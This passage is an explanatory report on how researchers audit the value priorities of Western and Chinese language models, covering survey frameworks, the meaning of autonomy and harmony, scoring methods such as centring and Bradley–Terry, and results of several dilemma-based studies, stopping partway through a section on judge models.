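# Cross-cultural audits of value priorities in large language models: autonomy, harmony and the comparison of Western and Chinese systems

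## What does it mean to say that a language model ranks one value above another?

A cross-cultural value audit tests which social values a language model's answers put first and which human population those answers most resemble. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Researchers either give a model survey questions written for people or ask it for advice about a dilemma, then compare the results across models, languages and countries. Since 2024, much of this work has compared models made in the United States with models made in China. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that the Western models favour autonomy and the Chinese models favour harmony.

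To assess such a claim, we need to know what counts as a program ranking values and what "autonomy" and "harmony" mean, which is the harder question.

### How a model comes to favour one answer

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm runs an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly, but what counts as plausible depends on its training text. If most of the advice columns in that text tell grown children to follow their own path, the network becomes more likely to produce similar advice.

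Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. People pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Many developers also write down principles, such as honesty or respect for the user's choices, and have a model grade answers against them. Kan and colleagues attribute the regional difference in their results to both pretraining and human feedback.

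An audit can study a model's priorities without settling whether the model holds values in the way a person does. Priorities show up in the model's answers either way, because it is hard to give advice without them. Suppose a 28-year-old woman has just been offered the job she always wanted in a distant city, but her aging parents want her close by, and she asks a chatbot what to do. The answer puts autonomy first if it starts from her career and treats her parents' wishes as a pressure to manage. It puts harmony first if it starts from how the family could settle the matter together and treats the job as one consideration among several. Even a balanced reply has to mention something first and leave something out.

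*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) contrasts a language model with a search engine, which retrieves existing views. The model generates the advice itself, and that advice carries assumptions about individual autonomy, family obligation, religious duty and deference to authority. Hundreds of millions of people now consult models on decisions involving these matters.

### Values and value priorities

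Many audits borrow the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. In *Basic Human Values*, he says that a person's values form a hierarchy, and that this is a defining feature that distinguishes values from norms and attitudes.

The ordering matters because people rate nearly every value as important. Respondents to Schwartz's survey rate each value from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and Schwartz gave the scale more points at the upper end because most ratings fall there. Behaviour depends on how people weigh competing values against each other. In one experiment, 90 participants in Israel chose how to split money with an unidentified partner. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% chose the cooperative split.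 In every other group, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did.

A *value priority* is how important a respondent considers one value relative to others, rather than how highly they rate it on its own. A respondent who rates autonomy 6 and harmony 5 has the same priority between them as one who rates them 4 and 3. This report deals with two broad families of values. *Individualist values*, such as autonomy, self-direction and achievement, centre on the person's own choices and goals, while *relational values*, such as harmony, family obligation and loyalty, centre on ties and duties to others.

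A natural way to define a model's priority between two values is by how often it sides with each. Researchers can give the model a set of questions in which autonomy and harmony conflict, asking each one several times because its answers can vary between runs. If $p$ is the share of answers that side with autonomy, the model ranks autonomy above harmony on those questions when $p > 0.5$. The claim that Western models favour autonomy *more than Chinese models do* is easily confused with this one, but it means that $p_W > p_C$, which can be true even when both groups rank autonomy first, say at 0.8 and 0.6.

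Data on people suggest that we should expect the comparative claim, that one system gives a value higher priority than another system does. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that the value hierarchies of 83% of their samples correlated at .80 or higher with a single order shared across cultures. National differences are largely departures from that order, and they use data from Singapore and the United States to argue that a group's hierarchy can be interpreted correctly only by comparing it with the shared one. Likewise, if a Chinese model puts some value at the top, this is evidence of a Chinese character only if models and people elsewhere do not put it there too.

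### The frameworks that audits borrow

Audits rarely invent their own list of values. They take one from cross-cultural psychology, usually together with its questionnaire and its human data.

Schwartz's theory of individual values has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values conflict. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, and achievement and power lie opposite benevolence and universalism. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations.

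Geert Hofstede's individualism score describes whole societies. Komisarof and Akaliyski, in *New developments in Hofstede’s Individualism-Collectivism*, quote its definition as the degree to which people in a society are integrated into groups. At the individualist end, people look after themselves and their immediate family. At the collectivist end, strong in-groups, often extended families, protect their members in exchange for loyalty. The original scores rest largely on surveys of IBM employees from 1967 and 1973 about what they wanted from a job. Wanting personal time, freedom and challenge counted as individualist, while wanting training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills counted as collectivist.

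On Hofstede's older individualism scale, the United States came first with 91 and Guatemala last with 6, in the list that Maricopa Community Colleges reproduce. In October 2023 The Culture Factor, a consultancy built on Hofstede's work, replaced these scores amid doubts about the old data and questionnaire items, and the United States now scores 60, two points below Japan. An audit that uses Hofstede's scores therefore has to state which edition. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* also warn that a country's score is meaningless without a comparison. Hofstede himself insisted that "cultures are not king-size individuals". A language model is neither a society nor a member of one, so giving it a Hofstede score uses the instrument for something it was not designed to measure.

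GLOBE, a research programme on leadership and organisations, asked managers in about sixty societies to describe both how their society is and how it should be. It scores collectivism separately for institutions and for in-groups such as families.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has collected nationally representative answers in more than 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed many of these answers into two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression, and plotted countries on a map. An auditor can put a model on the same map by asking it the same questions. Other audits use only some of the questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 19, which ask for a rating from 1 to 10 of whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified.

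The second instrument in that audit was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2). It has 36 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. The statements cover six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward in line with merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One loyalty item is about teaching children to be loyal to their country.

National measures of individualism agree fairly well on which countries are more individualist. The online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism* report correlations between .70 and .92 across 37 countries among Hofstede's original score, its later revision, GLOBE's score, a combined index from the WVS and a scale of Schwartz's. The Schwartz scale runs from autonomy to *embeddedness* and does not include harmony.

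### Autonomy and harmony are not two ends of one scale

Besides his theory of individuals, Schwartz has a theory of cultures, in which "autonomy" and "harmony" are technical terms. It is based on three problems that every society has to solve. The first is how far people are separate from their groups. Autonomy cultures encourage people to cultivate their own preferences and ideas, while embeddedness cultures encourage them to find meaning in relationships and a shared way of life. The second is how to get people to behave responsibly, where the theory contrasts egalitarianism with hierarchy. The third is how people should treat human and natural resources. Harmony cultures emphasise fitting into the social and natural world and accepting it as it is, while mastery cultures encourage people to direct and change it.

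The survey items show how far Schwartz's categories are from everyday usage. The harmony score combines four items: a world of beauty, a world at peace, protecting the environment, and unity with nature. None of them concerns parents. The woman who turns down the job for her family's sake is expressing embeddedness, whose items include honouring parents and elders, obedience, politeness and reciprocating favours. Loyalty counts towards egalitarianism. "Independent" and "choosing own goals" count towards mastery, although most people would class them as autonomy. Since mastery opposes harmony in Schwartz's scheme, independence does too in a limited sense, but harmony here is closer to environmentalism than to family peace.

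Schwartz's theory of individual values includes harmony in its definition of security, "safety, harmony, and stability of society, of relationships, and of self", rather than treating it as a separate value. Hofstede describes collectivist societies as concerned with maintaining harmony, but none of his six original job items measures it. The MFQ-2 has no foundation called autonomy or harmony.

The Confucian term for harmony (*he*), which most readers will think of when they see "Chinese" next to "harmony", has yet another meaning. A translation of *The Analects of Confucius* renders passage 13.23 as "The Superior Man is in harmony but does not follow the crowd", and adds that the inferior man does the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* calls it a typical misconception that harmony means agreement and conformity. It cites the earlier thinker Yan Ying, who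 compared harmony to a soup in which vinegar, sauce, salt and plum balance the strong flavour of the meat or fish. Yan Ying argued that a good ruler does not pick only ministers who agree with him, and works to reconcile their different views. Some tension remains, and people have to keep re-creating the balance. *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) argues further that harmony and the freedom to think differently can support each other, though conflict between them is always possible.

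Autonomy splits up in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates three things that the word usually bundles:

1. giving individual interests priority over the group's when they conflict;
2. leaving people free to choose among a wide range of ways to live;
3. living by one's own understanding of what is right, even when others disagree.

Confucian ethics largely accepts item 3. Confucius praises acting independently of convention, and Mencius and Xunzi, the tradition's next great thinkers, hold that one must speak up when a ruler goes wrong, though none of them argues for protecting the person who does. Most interpreters think it rejects item 2. It also rejects item 1, but without putting the group first, since it treats the good of the family and the good of each member as part of each other. The encyclopedia's example is the sage-king Shun, who married without telling his father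 because he knew his father would forbid it. Mencius defends this as the act of a good son, since being refused would have left Shun bitter towards his parents.

If staying would leave the woman with the job offer resentful for years, Mencius's reasoning could favour going, for the sake of the relationship. An auditor who codes "take the job" as autonomy and "stay" as harmony would score this advice as individualist. I don't think any relabelling of the options fixes this, because the difference is in the reasons given.

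Harmony also has a political meaning in modern China. It is one of the twelve "core socialist values" that the Communist Party promotes, as is freedom. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values, so a Chinese model's endorsement of "harmony" could come from official vocabulary as easily as from the *Analects*.

### What "Chinese model" and "Western model" cover

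Both labels refer only to model origin, meaning the country of the organisation that developed the model. They don't specify the language of the question or any persona, meaning an instruction to answer as, for example, a Chinese national. Haslett and colleagues vary language and persona separately, giving each model the same surveys in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American one or none.

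Findings about "Western models" are usually about a handful of Californian companies. The ten non-Chinese models in that audit all come from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though some other studies include a European developer such as the French company Mistral. The United States is not the most individualist country either. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) describes a study of 102 countries that ranked Sweden first for individualism. On its 100-point scale, Great Britain scored 7.5 points above the United States, and Japan's score was only 2.2 points from the American one.

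The label "Chinese" covers models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and others, which differ in size, age and training and need not agree. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared Chinese and American models on Hofstede's dimensions, each in its "native" language. DeepSeek scored highest of all the models on indulgence (roughly, how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves), contrary to what Hofstede's scores for China would predict. Taken together, the two Chinese models still matched Chinese values closely. The paper suggests that each may capture a different and equally valid side of a culture that combines socialism and Confucian principles with fierce competition and meritocracy. That explanation may be right, but it could fit almost any result.

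### From tests of GPT to comparisons with China

In the first audits, in 2023, Cao and colleagues gave language models questionnaires adapted from established value surveys, and Arora and colleagues had an older type of model, built to fill in missing words, complete sentences about values. The same year, Atari and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT models and found that the answers resembled those of people in countries culturally close to the United States. Nearly all the evidence came from American-made models, so researchers could not tell whether this resemblance came from American developers or from something all language models share.

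Chinese models allowed researchers to test that question. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini with two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, and reported individualist values in the American models and collectivist values in the Chinese ones. Their only human reference sample was 30 Chinese university students. In 2025, Haslett and colleagues expanded the comparison to twenty models and thousands of respondents from both countries.

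In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) analysed 105 benchmarks that measure how well models fit particular cultures. They found that 97.1% of the datasets use the majority view within a group as the target, so they mostly leave out disagreement within a country.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* argues that a model given a questionnaire that is obviously about values may produce curated answers that differ from what it tells an ordinary user. The paper instead presents models with personal dilemmas, with users from ten countries, and has other language models score the advice. The three models it tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are all American.

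## How are a model's answers turned into a ranking of values?

Auditors usually rank a model's values in one of two ways. They compare the ratings it gives to each value separately, or they make it choose between two options that represent different values and count how often it chooses each value. (Some instead have a second model score free-text advice, which has its own problems.) Both methods involve technical choices, and some of these determine which of two models appears to favour harmony.

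### From ratings to relative scores

Most ratings come from questionnaires designed for people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) notes that recent studies of models' values rely mainly on self-report instruments such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which covers Schwartz's ten values with 40 short portraits. One portrait, which counts towards self-direction, describes a man who wants to make his own decisions and be free to plan. The respondent rates each portrait from 1 ("Not at all like me") to 6 ("Very much like me").

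With a language model, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The auditor picks the items and decides which value each one measures.
2. A prompt presents one item and the rating scale, often with an instruction to reply with a number only.
3. The auditor repeats the question several times, or switches off the randomness and asks once.
4. Averaging over runs gives a mean for each item, and averaging over items gives a mean for each value.
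5. The auditor subtracts the model's overall average from each of these means. This is *centring*, and it leaves only relative importance.
6. Sorting the values by score gives the ranking.

Matching items to values is harder for harmony than for autonomy. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) maps Chinese social values onto Schwartz's, matching freedom to a single item under self-direction and harmony to items under tradition, universalism and benevolence.

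Here is an invented example of what centring does:

| | Autonomy | Harmony | Achievement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Model B, raw | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Model A, centred | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Model B, centred | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |

A scores higher on harmony in the raw ratings (5.2 against 4.6), but B scores higher after centring (+0.6 against +0.2). Centring doesn't change the order of values within each model, so it matters only when we compare models. The centred comparison is the right one if A uses higher numbers for everything, but it removes a difference that matters if A really endorses all three values more strongly. We can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

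The centred score also depends on what else is in the questionnaire. If the auditor adds power, which A rates 1.0 and B rates 4.0, both averages become 4.0. Harmony then gets +1.2 in A and +0.6 in B, so A now scores higher than B on harmony, even though neither model's answers about harmony have changed. The gap between autonomy and harmony is 0.4 in favour of autonomy for A and 0.2 in favour of harmony for B, whatever else is on the list. An auditor who only wants to compare those two values can use the gap without centring.

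### Comparing whole profiles

Often the question is how closely a model's whole set of ratings resembles another model's, or a person's. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two lists of ratings $x$ and $y$,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

This equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. It is of little use on raw ratings, because they are all positive and so any two lists look alike. Models A and B score 0.997. A third model, C, swaps A's ratings for autonomy and achievement, which reverses A's ranking, but still scores 0.97 with A.

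The remedy is to standardise each respondent's ratings first, as Haslett and colleagues do in their comparison of twenty models with Chinese and American respondents. Standardising means subtracting the respondent's mean $\bar{x}$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s_x$, so that $z_{x,i}=(x_i-\bar{x})/s_x$. With $n$ ratings, the squares of the standardised ratings add up to $n$. The denominator of the cosine is then $\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}=n$, which gives

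$$\cos(z_x,z_y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{s_x s_y}=r$$

where $r$ is Pearson's correlation. (Centring alone would give the same number, since the cosine ignores the length of the lists.) The similarity between A and C drops from 0.97 to −0.88, as it should. A and B get 0.92.

The correlation of 0.92 may be misleading, since A and B differ on whether autonomy or harmony comes first. About 70% of the sum used to compute it comes from achievement, which both models rate low. Two systems can therefore have very similar profiles and still differ on the two values that an audit is meant to compare.

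### DeepSeek's low ratings for ambition

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) used ratings of the 40 PVQ items to compare a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, with two American ones, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Segerer expected DeepSeek to put more weight than the others on benevolence and universalism, which Schwartz groups as *self-transcendence*, and less on power and achievement, which he groups as *self-enhancement*.

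Segerer analysed the ratings with a Bayesian ordinal regression. An ordinal regression estimates how likely a rating is to reach each step of the scale, without assuming that the steps are equally far apart. Each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of a higher rating, and the Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for it. Gemini and the openness values (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) served as the baseline.

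All three models rated the self-transcendence items higher, with a coefficient of 1.27, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 3.5. DeepSeek did not favour these items any more than the other two models did, with an extra coefficient of 0.35 and an interval from −0.71 to 1.40. It did differ on power and achievement, where its extra coefficient of −2.08 cuts the odds of a higher rating to about an eighth.

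The interval for that last number runs from −5.28 to −0.096, which corresponds to a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 9% to nearly 200-fold. A wide interval is expected because the PVQ-40 has only seven items on power and achievement. DeepSeek's ratings for these values were probably lower, but the study provides very little information about how much lower.

DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings are a bigger problem for the cultural interpretation. On an item about impressing others, it replied that it is an AI with no ambitions and no wish to impress anyone. Gemini also disclaimed a personal desire to impress, but it reasoned that its developers evaluate its performance, which is a bit like seeking success, and chose "a little like me". Segerer recognises that DeepSeek's low ratings don't amount to a rejection of the values and might reflect a design choice about how a chatbot should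 describe itself.

This alternative fits the rest of the results well. An assistant that describes itself literally can say that it likes helping people, which keeps its benevolence ratings high, but it can't plausibly say that it wants to get rich, have an exciting life or enjoy itself. DeepSeek's average rating for the openness values was also well below the other two models' averages. Openness includes self-direction, so these ratings are the data closest to autonomy, but the regression has no term that tests them separately.

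*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that language models in general tend to favour universalism and benevolence and to oppose power and achievement. DeepSeek's profile looks like a stronger version of this pattern. Because the sample includes only one Chinese model, an effect of model origin can't be separated from the traits of one company's product.

### From choices to scores

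Questionnaire results also shift with the prompt language, the response format and the order of the questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how researchers turned to forced choice to avoid these weaknesses. The model has to pick between two options that each stand for a different value.

To turn the picks into scores, auditors often use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each value $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the probability that it beats value $j$ is

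$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

The difference between two scores is then $\theta_i-\theta_j=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of contests that $i$ wins against $j$. If autonomy beats harmony 60 times in 100, the difference is $\ln(60/40)\approx 0.41$. This is about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is the same model in different units.

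Only the differences between scores are meaningful. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) points out, in its account of chatbot rankings, that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 0.41 for autonomy and 0 for harmony are therefore equivalent to scores of 10.41 and 10.

The model can also predict the result for a pair of values that were never compared. If harmony is chosen over achievement also 60 times in 100, the differences add up to 0.81, and autonomy should be chosen over achievement about 69 times in 100. The method can therefore rank many values without comparing every pair, as long as a chain of comparisons links them all. If truth has only been compared with loyalty, and community only with the individual, the data can't show whether truth ranks above community.

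The wording of a question can affect which value a model chooses. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* fits a Bradley–Terry model to 3,302 separate values and adds a bias term for questions whose phrasing favours one side. The order of the options can also affect the choice. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found a significant order effect in all 18 model configurations where they could test for it properly, with ten leaning towards the first option and eight towards the second. Careful auditors therefore ask every question in both orders.

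### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of values and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and $n$ values,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Models A and B from the earlier example put two of the three pairs of values in the same order, so their tau is 0.33, although their ratings correlate at 0.92. Tau counts the swap of autonomy and harmony as a full disagreement, however close the ratings of those two values are.

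For a real case, take Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They put ten models through dilemmas between Schwartz's values and had GPT-4o score how far each answer acted on the value in question. For two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, they list the full ranking:

| Value | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
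|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 3 |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 5 | 7 |
| Tradition | 6 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 8 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 5 |
| Power | 9 | 10 |
| Hedonism | 10 | 9 |

The American and Chinese models' rankings of ten values agree on the order of 38 of the 45 possible pairs, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.69. Both models rank self-direction fourth. The Chinese model ranks conformity lower and stimulation higher than the American model does, which is the reverse of the cultural stereotype.

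Which model ranks harmony higher depends on how we define harmony. *Same Values, Different Languages?* maps it to a combination of tradition, universalism and benevolence. The average rank of these values is slightly higher in the Chinese model, Qwen3-Max (3.0), than in GPT-5.2 (3.7). But Schwartz's definition of security also mentions harmony, and security ranks first in GPT-5.2 and third in Qwen3-Max. Two models are far too few to compare regions, but a larger sample would have the same ambiguity.

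### Every gain for one value is a loss for another

In a forced choice, one value can win only if another loses, so for any model, half of all results are wins and half are losses.

The scores don't measure how strongly a model endorses a value in absolute terms. A model that finds both options attractive can make the same choices as one that finds both repellent. If a developer trained a model to endorse every value more strongly, its ranking would not change. A near-even split may also come from indifference rather than from two strong commitments. Even a decisive split may hide indifference, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that many models choose a neutral answer when the format offers one.

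A change in how a model treats one value also shifts the scores of the rest. Suppose a Western and a Chinese model both split evenly between autonomy and harmony, but the Western model prefers each of them to achievement 60% of the time and the Chinese model 90% of the time. Autonomy and harmony then each have an average win rate of 55% in the Western model and 70% in the Chinese one. The models differ only in how they treat achievement, though in a sense the Chinese model does give harmony a higher priority, and it could be reported that way.

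Centred ratings have the same property because they always add up to zero. If Segerer had centred the ratings, DeepSeek's low ratings for power and achievement would have raised its ratings for the other values, including benevolence, and the failed hypothesis might have appeared to be supported. The safest results to compare between models are therefore head-to-head results for a specific pair of values, with average scores used as background.

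### Community over the individual, in models from both regions

The best-known dilemma result comparing Chinese and Western models comes from *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They report that models from both regions choose truth over loyalty, the long term over the short term, and community over the individual. From this they infer "deeply embedded collectivist orientations that transcend regional boundaries". If that were right, it would undercut the idea that Western models are individualist and Chinese models are not.

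The figures are reprinted from *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024). Yuan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet write dilemmas in 23 domains, from healthcare to the military, and kept 1,730. Each dilemma sets one value against another and offers two actions. The researchers put every dilemma to 20 models in four ways: a direct choice, a question about whether one action is better than the other, and both of these with the order reversed. They counted only the dilemmas on which a model gave the same answer all four times, and dropped nine models that were too rarely consistent.

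Among the eleven remaining models, truth beat loyalty 93% of the time, the long term beat the short term 84% of the time, community beat the individual 72% of the time, and mercy beat justice 68% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, truth leads loyalty by 2.66 and community leads the individual by 0.96. Values from different pairs were never compared with each other, so the results show four separate priorities and don't add up to a ranking.

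Only two of the eleven models, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B, are Chinese. That is enough to show that a model from either region can favour community, but not to compare the regions. Liu, Gu and colleagues also describe how choices change over five escalating steps, but Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas have no such steps. The description matches a different study, by Wu, Sheng and colleagues, which is covered below.

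The same data also contain evidence against the collectivist reading. Loyalty is as much a relational value as community is, and it loses more than nine times in ten. "Community" in this corpus means putting the needs of a group, or of most of its members, before those of one person. A strict utilitarian from any culture might do the same in a dilemma about public health or government. A model can easily favour the public good while giving little weight to family obligations.

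In one published example, a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating on his wife. The "truth" option is to confront him and urge him to confess, and the "loyalty" option is to keep his secret. Many people would also call the first option loyal, since it gives him the chance to put things right himself. Here too, an action gets the same label whatever the reasons for choosing it.

One finding supports a firm preference for community. When the prompt stated that the opposite value mattered more, models almost always switched between truth and loyalty, but switched between the individual and the community only about 60% of the time.

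### Other rankings from generated dilemmas

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a better mix of models. Four of the nine are Chinese: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4. GPT-4o wrote 3,302 dilemmas that get worse over five steps, and each model was given its own earlier choices as it moved through the steps. Each action was labelled with a moral concern by majority vote among GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, so two of the Chinese models tested also helped to set the labels.

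Most of the models ranked the values in the same order: care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. Liberty, the value closest to autonomy, and loyalty, the one closest to group ties, are both at the bottom. In direct contests between them, liberty won 54% of the time on average, a score difference of only 0.16. The near-universal ranking makes it unlikely that this average comes from Chinese models strongly favouring loyalty and Western ones strongly favouring liberty.

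*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks 16 values by Elo score, using 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action. The leading models, including DeepSeek's, all put privacy first or second. They differ on care, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 rank in their top three and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rank tenth and eleventh. This difference does not separate American from Chinese models, since Gemini is also American. The list of values comes from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is poorly suited to finding a specifically Chinese priority.

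*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tests three models on everyday dilemmas, using trade-offs drawn from requests for advice on social media. All three prefer "Exploration & Growth" to "Benevolence & Connection", which comes last. This seems inconsistent with a 72% preference for community. The most likely explanation is that choosing between one person's interests and the public's is different from choosing between someone's career and their relationships, as the woman with the job offer must.

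### Ratings and choices often disagree

Ratings and choices can produce different rankings, so it matters which an auditor uses. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values was more important, then compared the answers with the rankings from the dilemmas. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. For both models, privacy ranked fourteenth in the direct answers and first in the choices.

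That comparison changes the situation as well as the method, since the direct questions are abstract and the dilemmas are about AI systems in trouble. Chetvergov and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 5,144 situations for every method. The typical rank correlation between value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and forced choices, 0.50 for forced choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. When the situations are the same, ratings and forced choices therefore produce related rankings, but neighbouring values can switch order.

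Zhang and colleagues show which values shift with how the models are questioned. They tested ten models, including six Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, and centred all the scores. When they moved from the PVQ-40 to concrete dilemmas, benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points on a six-point scale. Self-direction rose in eight, by an average of 0.65. Conformity fell in nine, and the average change was −0.99. When they then demanded an immediate choice with no compromise, tradition went back down in nine models and security rose in all ten.

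Tradition would thus rank lower for these models in a study that used only the questionnaire, or in one that used forced choices under pressure, than in one that used dilemmas. Autonomy has no clear advantage in either the questionnaire or the dilemmas. The dilemmas follow Schwartz's circle and set self-direction against security, conformity and tradition but never against benevolence, so they don't test how a model directly weighs a person's freedom against the welfare of those close to them.

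### One ranking or several?

A Bradley–Terry ranking assumes that a model has a single order of values, with some noise. Wu, Sheng and colleagues doubt this. In DeepSeek-V3, care beats sanctity 59% of the time and sanctity beats fairness 57% of the time, yet care beats fairness only 52% of the time. They call this a non-transitive cycle, though strictly it isn't one, since care still beats fairness more often than not. Still, a single ranking fits these results badly, because Bradley–Terry scores based on the first two win rates would predict about 66% for the third.

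*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests the assumption that a model's choices reflect one ranking. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. One task was the Moral Machine, in which a runaway car has to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B made choices that formed a cycle: it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across almost all models and tasks, the inconsistencies were larger than random noise around one ranking could produce, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

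Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. Their estimates of the effective number of rankings on the Moral Machine range from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. If they are right, the published ranking of an inconsistent model is an average that may not describe any single answer a user receives.

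These rankings may not be rival moral outlooks, however. The same analysis applied to the populations of American cities also produced 4.9 rankings for the open model OLMo 3 7B. Cities have only one correct order by population, so some of the apparent plurality on moral questions is probably systematic error.

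## What do models favour when people ask them for advice?

People usually describe a situation to a chatbot and ask what to do, and the model replies with several paragraphs. They rarely ask it to rate values or pick between two labelled options. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata tested three American models by asking for advice about situations. Their advice leaned towards the individual, most of all on women's careers and arranged marriage. The study's headline figures are meant to measure how far the advice departs from what people in each country believe, but they aren't valid because most of the survey questions behind them are the wrong ones.

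### Why some auditors ask for advice instead

One problem with questionnaires is that the order of the options affects models' answers, as it does in forced choice. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou found this in *Break the Checkbox*. They also report that models matched human cultural data better when they could answer freely.

Another problem is that a questionnaire may test only what a model knows. A model can know that many Indian parents expect a say in their child's marriage and still advise an Indian user to ignore their parents' wishes.

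Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, each ending in "What should I do?" The user wants to:

- leave a degree their parents chose,
- keep working after marriage,
- challenge a manager,
- turn down an arranged match,
- or see a therapist against the family's wishes.

The others concern an unhappy marriage, a job abroad for the eldest child of ageing parents, a religious event that clashes with work, a doctor's advice, and a relative who is harming outsiders.

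Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered these dilemmas under four conditions:

1. in English, with no mention of a country;
2. in the language of the user's country, with no mention of the country;
3. in that language, with a country label such as "I am from India";
4. in English, with the country label.

Condition 1 was the American baseline. The other three conditions each covered nine countries: Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan. Three models each answered ten dilemmas for the baseline and for the 27 combinations of country and condition, giving 840 replies.

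In most of the dilemmas the user already wants to go their own way, although Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric. The student hates the degree, and the wife says she does not want to give up her career. No user wants to stay close to family while friends urge them to think of themselves. A model that simply supports what the user wants would therefore look individualist in all ten countries. Some of the advice also has little to do with culture. Seeing a therapist on a doctor's recommendation after a year of severe anxiety is sensible anywhere, but here it probably counts as individualist because the family objects.

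### How judge models score the replies

A *judge model* is a language model that reads free text and gives it a numerical score. Jeripity Venkata used two, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and averaged their scores, much as *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak and colleagues, 2024) uses a jury of models. DeepSeek served only as a judge and no Chinese model gave advice, so the study can't compare Chinese and Western models.

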